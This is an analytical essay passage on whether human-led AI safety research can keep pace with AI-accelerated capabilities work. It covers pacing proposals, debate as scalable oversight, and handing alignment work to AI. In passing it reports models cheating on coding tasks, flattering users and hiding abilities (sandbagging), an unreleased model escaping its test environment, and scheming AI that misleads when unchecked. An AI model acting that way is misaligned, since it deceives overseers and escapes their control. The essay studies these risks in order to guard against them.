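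The company had automated much of its coding. The News International reports that AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work or more rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. If coding were holding back progress, a change that large in five months should have visibly increased the overall pace.

About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. A change that needed two short comments counts the same as one an engineer largely rewrote, so this percentage doesn't measure the human share of the work. Hours of human attention per change would be more informative, and could have fallen sharply while the percentage stayed the same.

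In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. By this he meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. His statement and the October finding could both be true, though they seem to conflict. AI may be doing more of the work while the overall pace stays the same because the remaining problems are getting harder. The pace may also have changed since September. The October finding is better evidence than the interview because it comes from a formal assessment.

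Anthropic seems to be in a different position. In its October assessment, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

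This is enough to decide the earlier example. If Anthropic used to take a year to produce a generation, a twofold speed-up cuts that to six months, and people who need nine months fall behind. They could keep up with a speed-up of at most 1.33 times, which is at the bottom of METR's range. At the top of the range, they would have four months.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. They also can't easily see the acceleration, because it appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could reasonably conclude that there was one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change. A safety programme that plans around public releases may therefore overestimate how much time it has.

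OpenAI's account falls between the other two. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work. That doesn't make research four times as fast, for the same reason that rapid coding didn't speed up Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with the company's figures for code and experiments. It adds that people still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and have the final say on whether to expand, halt or release a system.

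All three companies still rely on human judgement, but they don't intend to rely on it as much forever. OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI. Until METR's assessment, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

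That forecast depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company, and it was published quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. Google's experience and Naam's comparison are both reasons to expect a slower pace. Still, a safety programme that plans to keep relying on people would be unwise to assume that human work will limit the pace of capabilities research for much longer, because the companies are trying to end their own reliance on it.

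### When AI developers can't judge results either

Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, people safely use AI to get better at handling the next system. He worries most that the first loop will speed up sharply while the pace of human work still limits the second.

He takes some comfort in knowing that the first loop can also stall. Models cheat on coding tasks that matter for capabilities research, and they flatter their users. If a company asks an AI for an overall plan to build general AI, it may get one that fails because it caters to the company's mistaken ideas. A company that can't tell good AI research from bad will have trouble automating it, just as a safety team would.

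Commercial demand should also draw effort to the problem. Businesses want AI that can design products, form strategies and find cures, all of which are hard to evaluate quickly. If methods for judging such work also apply to alignment, safety researchers will benefit from research that others paid for. Carlsmith thinks this is especially likely if companies learn to automate sciences such as biology before AI development speeds up sharply.

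He finds this only partly reassuring, because a failed training run is easier to recover from than a mistaken safety argument, and because the help may come too late. AI companies may automate capabilities research first and turn to biology only when most of the acceleration is over.

AI developers may never find a way to judge vague work directly. They could instead train AI on tasks with clear scores until it becomes capable enough in general to do vague tasks well too. AI would then be able to help with conceptual research only once it was powerful enough for scheming to be a serious danger. Carlsmith's largest doubt is that alignment research may be harder to judge than capabilities research or the natural sciences.

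This is even less reassuring for a programme that reserves conceptual work for people. Carlsmith wants eventually to automate that work, so any good method for judging it would help him directly. The proposal would let people use such a method as an aid but leave the deciding judgements to them. An AI developer could use the same method to remove people from capabilities research altogether. The programme therefore gains time while no such method exists, but could fall behind capabilities research once somebody finds one.

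The models' failure at METR's evaluation-design task limits both safety and capabilities research, because capabilities researchers also need good new evaluations to tell whether a training method worked. If a 2027 model can design useful evaluations, AI companies will presumably use it for this. A safety programme would then have to decide whether its work would still count as human-led if it did the same.

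### Competition from developers with general tools

Specialized AI was supposed to speed up the checkable part of safety research without adding to the danger from general AI. That is difficult because safety research and general AI research use much the same tools. Cotton-Barratt's point about overlapping abilities applies to nearly every step of an experiment. For example, an agent that can find out why a training run failed can do so in a study of sycophancy or in a study of how to make models reason better. OpenAI presents this overlap as a benefit, since an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but an automated safety researcher can also do research that makes general AI more capable.

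A safety team could try to build tools that help only with safety. A classifier for sycophantic training examples comes close, because it offers little to someone who wants a more capable model. The most useful tools are less specific to safety. Software that plans and runs alignment experiments would also help a capabilities team if given a different score to improve. A safety programme that published a very good version could bring general AI sooner and leave itself less time to work.

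Keeping the tool secret wouldn't solve the problem, because other developers can already use general agents. Suppose two companies start with equally good models. One uses only specialized tools in its research and takes a year to build each generation, while the other uses general agents and takes six months. After two years, the first company has built two generations and the second has built four. The first company's people may have made every judgement about their own systems in time, but the most capable systems are now two generations beyond any they have assessed.

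People doing the uncheckable part of safety work have to keep pace with the fastest developer whose systems could do serious harm. A developer therefore can't establish that they are keeping pace by looking only at its own schedule. If Google's rate of progress has not increased and Anthropic's has doubled, people have to finish on Anthropic's timetable.

The same problem could also arise within a single company if its capabilities staff use general agents while its safety staff have to use specialized ones, because the restriction would slow only the safety work. Within a company, the proposal makes sense only if it covers both groups.

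The competition argument can be overstated, however, because research speed is only one influence on who moves first. Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and a restricted company with that much computing power might stay ahead of a poorer one that uses general agents. General agents also create problems for their owners when they cheat on tasks, hide poor work, or get into systems they should not touch. The slower company's findings may also apply to the faster company's models, though they would help only if the slower company published them in time and the faster one acted on them.

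Not every competitor wants to go as fast as possible. Kahn reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped for a slowdown. But OpenAI published its progress towards automated research at the same time, which suggests that one person's preference changes little while rival companies continue.

### Whether safety gains more from extra labour

Even if safety and capabilities researchers get the same tools, a defender of automated safety research can argue that safety gains more from them. Capabilities research needs enormous computing power, which extra labour can't replace, while much alignment research needs little. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, agents tested each idea in about half an hour on one graphics processor. The April experiment on weak teachers cost about $18,000 in total, less than the $23,000 that Udinmwen says OpenAI's heaviest users can spend on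 coding agents in a day.

Safety research also has few people, so cheap labour could change it more. At the August study's price of about $4 an hour in model fees, running a thousand agents day and night for a year would cost about $35 million. They would work about six times as many hours as the roughly 730 people in technical AI safety, though only on work that somebody can score.

Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose safety research relies more on labour, with a made-up exponent of 0.8, and computing power stays the same in both fields. If AI makes all labour four times as fast, safety progress speeds up more than capabilities progress.

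If people keep 30% of the work, in fixed proportion to the rest, the fourfold gain in labour falls to 2.1-fold under Amdahl's law.

| Who keeps human steps | Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Neither field | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Both fields keep 30% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Only safety research keeps 30% | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Safety research gains on capabilities research as long as waiting for people slows both fields equally, but it loses ground if only capabilities researchers automate their remaining judgements. With these exponents, safety research would have to reduce its human share to below about 18% to keep its advantage over a fully automated competitor. The share would probably need to be lower still, because running many experiments substitutes for judgement better in capabilities research, where developers trust their scores.

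The calculation also assumes that safety teams get the agents. A company under pressure from rivals has an obvious reason to assign them to capabilities work instead, where their results bring in revenue. The extra labour helps safety keep pace only if someone sets aside enough of it for that purpose, and only while a large part of capabilities research is still limited by how fast people work. Google's 88% is one of the few public figures that bear on the second condition. If it falls quickly over the next year, safety researchers should expect their deadlines to come sooner, even if their own work is going well.

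## Choosing what to do if people fall behind

If 200 people need nine months to make the judgements that each new generation of AI requires, and a new generation arrives every six months, they will fall further behind unless something changes. Developers could slow down. People could turn some of the judgements into checkable work, find more or better people to make them, or give some of them to general AI.

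The table shows how much each response would have to achieve in two cases. In the first, people have 300 person-years of work that they can do in any order. In the second, they need four insights that build on one another and take three months each.

| Response | 300 person-years in any order | Four insights in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow general AI | A generation every nine months | A generation every twelve months |
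| Make more of the work checkable | Only 200 person-years left to judge | Quick tests replace two of the insights |
| Increase human capacity | 300 people | The same people think twice as fast |
| Give work to general AI | AI does 100 of the person-years | AI quickly supplies two of the insights |

### Slowing general AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company wants to use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and it will extend the delay if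 it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This figure comes from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks the estimate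 is slightly too low.

Both can be right, because Amodei is measuring how far Anthropic might fall behind a competitor, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous, which depends mostly on research that hasn't stopped. While pretraining waits, Anthropic's researchers can still improve their algorithms and run smaller experiments, so the model they start training in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. The main loss is six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6% faster, for example, a 42-day delay sets research back by about two and a half days.

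The six weeks matter more than that to people who have to decide what this model's training should aim for, because they cover half of the three months those people were short. But the deadlines for later models hardly change.

A waiting period has a larger effect for its length, because it applies to every new model and so slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The effect is still limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

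*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. The company would log and classify every job its chips run and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of the company's computing power to 19%, and other research rises from 4% to 11%. The limit covers any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Much automated alignment research could therefore fall under the limit and compete with capabilities research for the same chips.

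| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

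All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, and they are very uncertain. The estimates for the waiting periods also assume that companies stick to those periods throughout the rapid progress. Even so, nothing Anthropic has promised so far comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the details, he thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50.

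The longer wait would still help people who judge finished models. The 200 people in the example need three months for that part of their work, so 90 days would be just about enough, but 14 days would be too short. But Amodei's rule would restrict only capabilities research, so the company could use the model for other things before anyone had finished judging it.

A single pause also can't fix a permanent mismatch between how fast new AI generations arrive and how fast people can do their part of the work. If generations keep arriving every six months after a three-month pause, people fall behind by another three months each time. They need a lasting speed limit or a way to reduce the work.

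Competition is the main objection to anything longer. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A country acting alone does seem able to gain only a little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

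One reply is that an American slowdown would slow China too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which speeds up research as AI does more of the work. These replies are fairly convincing for a delay of some months, after which American companies could use their chips to pull ahead again. They don't support pausing alone for ten years, because a country gets little from its extra computing power while it holds back its own research.

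A pause of many years would need an agreement between countries. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervise those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the proposed limit, so the ban would stop training at a scale that companies passed long ago. Inspectors would enforce it by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

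The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a partial halt, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lifland proposes that American companies pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and resume, slowly, only if negotiations fail. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible.

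OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested tying the length of a slowdown to progress in safety. Developers would agree on common limits for their models and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. This would suit a programme that depends on human judgement, because the slowdown would last as long as the work took. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies could game the measure. For instance, a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would raise its perplexity on ordinary text.

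A company can begin a delay within days. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A law takes about two years, judging by New York and California, and nobody can say how long a treaty would take.

A slowdown has failed if the list of unanswered questions about the next model is no shorter at the end. It is also failing if a company announces delays but its internal models keep improving at the same rate, which outsiders can't easily see. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later training stages anyway. Audited figures for computing power would help answer that.

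How people use the time is at least as important as how much they get. In a year without a new generation, 200 people working at twice their normal speed could do 400 person-years of work. That would clear the 300 person-years they had fallen behind after three generations and leave 100 for reducing the work that later generations require.

### Making more of the work checkable

People can reduce their future work by building measures that replace judgements they would otherwise have to repeat. Suppose they spend 20 person-years on each model generation arguing about whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If a trusted measure takes 50 person-years to develop and another 5 each generation to check that it still works, it saves 15 person-years a generation. With a new generation every six months, the savings equal the development work after 20 months.

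To save the 100 person-years they need, the 200 people would have to build about seven such measures. That would take 350 person-years, or nearly two years of work for all of them. They can't spare that time if they are already behind, so they have good reason to start early or to combine this response with a slowdown.

Formal statements could save people more work. Theorists still have to judge whether a statement captures their concern, but they may be able to reuse both that judgement and the proof for many systems. However, the proof may depend on conditions that somebody has to test on each new model.

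Scalable oversight helps with questions that people can't yet measure or formalize. Carlsmith's list of methods includes splitting a judgement into smaller tasks, training AI to imitate human judges, writing explicit principles for AI to apply, and debate.

A person might use debate, for example, when agents have run 400 experiments on a new training method and the person has to judge whether the method made a model more honest. Reading all the results would take months.

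1. One AI argues that the method worked. False answers fell from 20% to 5%, it claims, and the model wasn't just recognizing the tests.
2. A second AI, which earns a reward if the judge sides with it, looks for the weakest point. It accepts the fall but disputes the claim about recognizing tests.
3. The first AI gives three reasons for that claim. The tests resembled ordinary use, the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned testing, and false answers fell just as much in 1,000 conversations with real users.
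4. The second AI disputes the last reason, claiming that 600 of those conversations were also in the training data.
5. The judge runs a simple program to compare the two sets of files. If it finds about 600 matches, the second AI wins, and if it finds almost none, the first AI wins.

The judge has settled the dispute by comparing files once. If every claim in an argument rests on five others and the argument is four levels deep, it has 625 end points, but the judge needs to examine only one. The method relies on the second AI being able to find any mistake.

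Debate works less well when the disputed point is a matter of judgement. The second AI could have disputed the claim that the tests resembled ordinary use. The debaters can break this into smaller questions that experiments can answer, such as whether the model can recognize a test by its length or its lack of typing errors. But the judge also has to decide whether the list of possible clues is complete. Breaking the dispute down further doesn't remove that question, because it concerns clues that nobody has thought of.

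Repeating the debate with other AIs also has limited value, because the AIs may share blind spots. Suppose judges reach the wrong answer after 20% of debates. If the errors were independent, the majority verdict of three debates would be wrong only about 10% of the time. But if all the debaters share a blind spot that misleads the judge on 10% of questions, no number of debates can bring the error rate below 10%.

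Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI debates about it. Human experts might have the same trouble assessing research far beyond their level. He expects scalable oversight to work much better for research at the level of the best human experts, which is all that an AI needs to produce at first.

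This response only moves the uncheckable part somewhere else, because somebody still has to judge whether a measure fits the worry, or whether a debate ended on the right question. Moving it can still save a lot of work, since people judge a measure once and use the result many times. Later evidence may also show them that they were wrong. The response helps less with new dangers, where people have no earlier judgement to reuse.

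Measures for familiar failures could help within months. New oversight methods take longer. Debate, for example, took five years to show a measured benefit, though faster experiments might shorten such delays.

Teams can watch for failure by recording what the judge has to decide at the end of each debate. If the share of factual questions doesn't rise over time, the method isn't making the work more checkable. A measure may be failing if its scores improve while the number of incidents in real use or results on fresh tests stay the same.

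### Increasing human capacity

Moving capabilities researchers into safety work is probably the fastest way to get more people. A company with 200 people in safety and 1,000 in capabilities research could move 100 capabilities researchers within weeks. This would give it the 300 safety researchers in the example and cut its capabilities staff by a tenth. At the safety field's recent growth rate, hiring those 100 people normally would take about two years. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is already moving a significant number of researchers into safety work. OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during its August pause, according to Heath.

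These researchers already know how to run experiments and recognize a suspicious result, but they may be no better than anyone else at alignment theory or at judging whether a whole system is safe. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving them old cases where the answer is now known and comparing their reasoning with that of experienced safety researchers.

Training new people takes much longer, since the number who can lead research will probably take four to seven years to double. A training programme that starts now will do little to help if people fall behind in 2027. It makes more sense alongside a long slowdown. If technical AI safety kept growing by 21% a year, it would go from roughly 730 people now to almost 5,000 in ten years.

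The best objection to relying on extra people is that they don't shorten work that has to happen in sequence. One reply is that much of the work can be done in parallel. Different reviewers can examine different experiments, and separate teams can look for flaws in the same safety argument. Where one insight has to wait for another, people would need to think faster or better.

Most proposed ways to enhance human abilities are slow. Even if parents could reliably select embryos for traits that make people better researchers, a child born in 2028 would be unlikely to lead a research programme before the early 2050s. Drugs could work much sooner, but no known drug seems to turn an average theorist into an exceptional one.

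The most radical possibility is whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. An emulation might work much faster than a person. At ten times normal speed, the four insights that take a year in the example would take about five weeks. Carlsmith also sees an advantage in that enhanced human minds might have human values by default, whereas developers have to work out how to give an AI such values.

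Nobody is close to simulating a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Carlsmith thinks AI might speed up the research a great deal. He supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would require too long a slowdown, and he thinks relying on it would be unwise. People would also have to decide whether a fast, copyable simulation of a person counts as a person when the aim is to keep humans making the judgements.

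A hiring programme is failing if the queue of unreviewed results keeps growing as fast as the staff, or if new reviewers do no better on the old cases after a year than when they started. A rising ratio of junior to senior researchers is an earlier warning. Enhancement is easier to judge, by whether any method has measurably improved the work of people who were already good researchers. So far, none seems to have.

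### Giving the remaining work to general AI

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that people aim first for a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith calls this an alignment MVP and defines it as AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People would then use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

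Carlsmith argues for this route on the grounds that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, which would make the rest of the work much faster. They might be able to build an MVP even if they could never make superintelligence safe on their own. He expects AI to be capable enough in time, because any AI that could take control from people could probably also do alignment research at the level of an MVP, so the difficulty is getting it to do that research safely.

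People could still supervise an alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research sound and safe. Before that point, an AI could run the whole research process while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. The research wouldn't have to wait for their evaluations.

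This response would still mean giving up the original proposal. The AI would have to be general to do theory as well as experiments, and it would make the deciding judgements, even if people could overrule them. A programme can use general AI to suggest objections or draft definitions and remain human-led, as long as people decide which to accept. It is no longer human-led if the next step goes ahead unless somebody objects.

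Whether people should accept this depends on whether they can know when to trust an AI on questions they can't check. Carlsmith argues that they can learn a good deal about this from experiments. When people can't fully judge a piece of work, they also consider who produced it and how. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed and consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. With an AI, people can study how its behaviour carries over from questions they can check to questions they can't.

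Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that an AI trained on both will do well on difficulty 3. People could also test whether training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher makes it reason like that researcher on new problems. Tools for inspecting the AI's internals might show whether it is trying to deceive people.

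Automating experiments would make this more practical, because agents could run very many such tests. That is why Carlsmith wants to automate the checkable part of alignment research first.

For alignment theory, a team could try this with questions that researchers have since answered. For example, it might train a model only on text from before 2020 and ask it to find the main flaw in the original debate proposal, which people found late in 2020. The results on the hardest questions would be more informative than the average. If the AI is right on 98% of the easy questions, 90% of the harder ones and 75% of the hardest, it would probably be right less than 75% of the time on open questions.

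Such tests may not be enough, mainly because a scheming AI could answer honestly when people can check and mislead them when they can't. Carlsmith accepts that studying behaviour doesn't work on such an AI, so people would need another way to rule out scheming. They don't have a reliable one, as METR's review of Anthropic's models showed.

Open questions may also differ in kind from the settled ones. A level 3 physics problem has the same sort of answer as a level 2 problem, but deciding what it would mean for a superhuman system to be honest may not resemble anything researchers have already settled. As Carlsmith himself points out, people also may not agree on whether an AI has reached the level of the best human experts, since those experts disagree about which alignment research is good.

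Time is another concern. Carlsmith worries that developers might build an alignment MVP and then not give it enough time, computing power or staff to finish the work. Lifland doesn't think people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up safety research. If Lifland is right, giving the work to AI would still require a long slowdown.

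Carlsmith could reply that people have a weak record on conceptual questions, so an AI doesn't have to be perfect to improve on it. That is a good reason to use AI heavily in this work, but a less persuasive reason to let AI decide. People usually make mistakes without trying to deceive their colleagues, while a scheming AI would choose which mistakes to make. The case for letting AI decide therefore depends more on progress in detecting scheming than on progress in AI's reasoning.

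This response could become available soon, since OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Alignment research may take longer to automate than capabilities research, because the field is young and has few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. Testing how far to trust the AI would take more time, and a developer in a hurry could easily skip it.

People should take work back from the AI if its accuracy drops sharply on the hardest questions they can still check, or if it hides what it can do. OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra hiding its abilities on safety research. Reviewers may also gradually stop understanding the AI's conclusions but keep approving them, which would be harder to notice. A team could test for this by regularly asking reviewers to explain, without AI help, why a conclusion they approved is correct. If fewer reviewers can do so each month,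 the team is approaching hand-off, even if nobody has decided on it.
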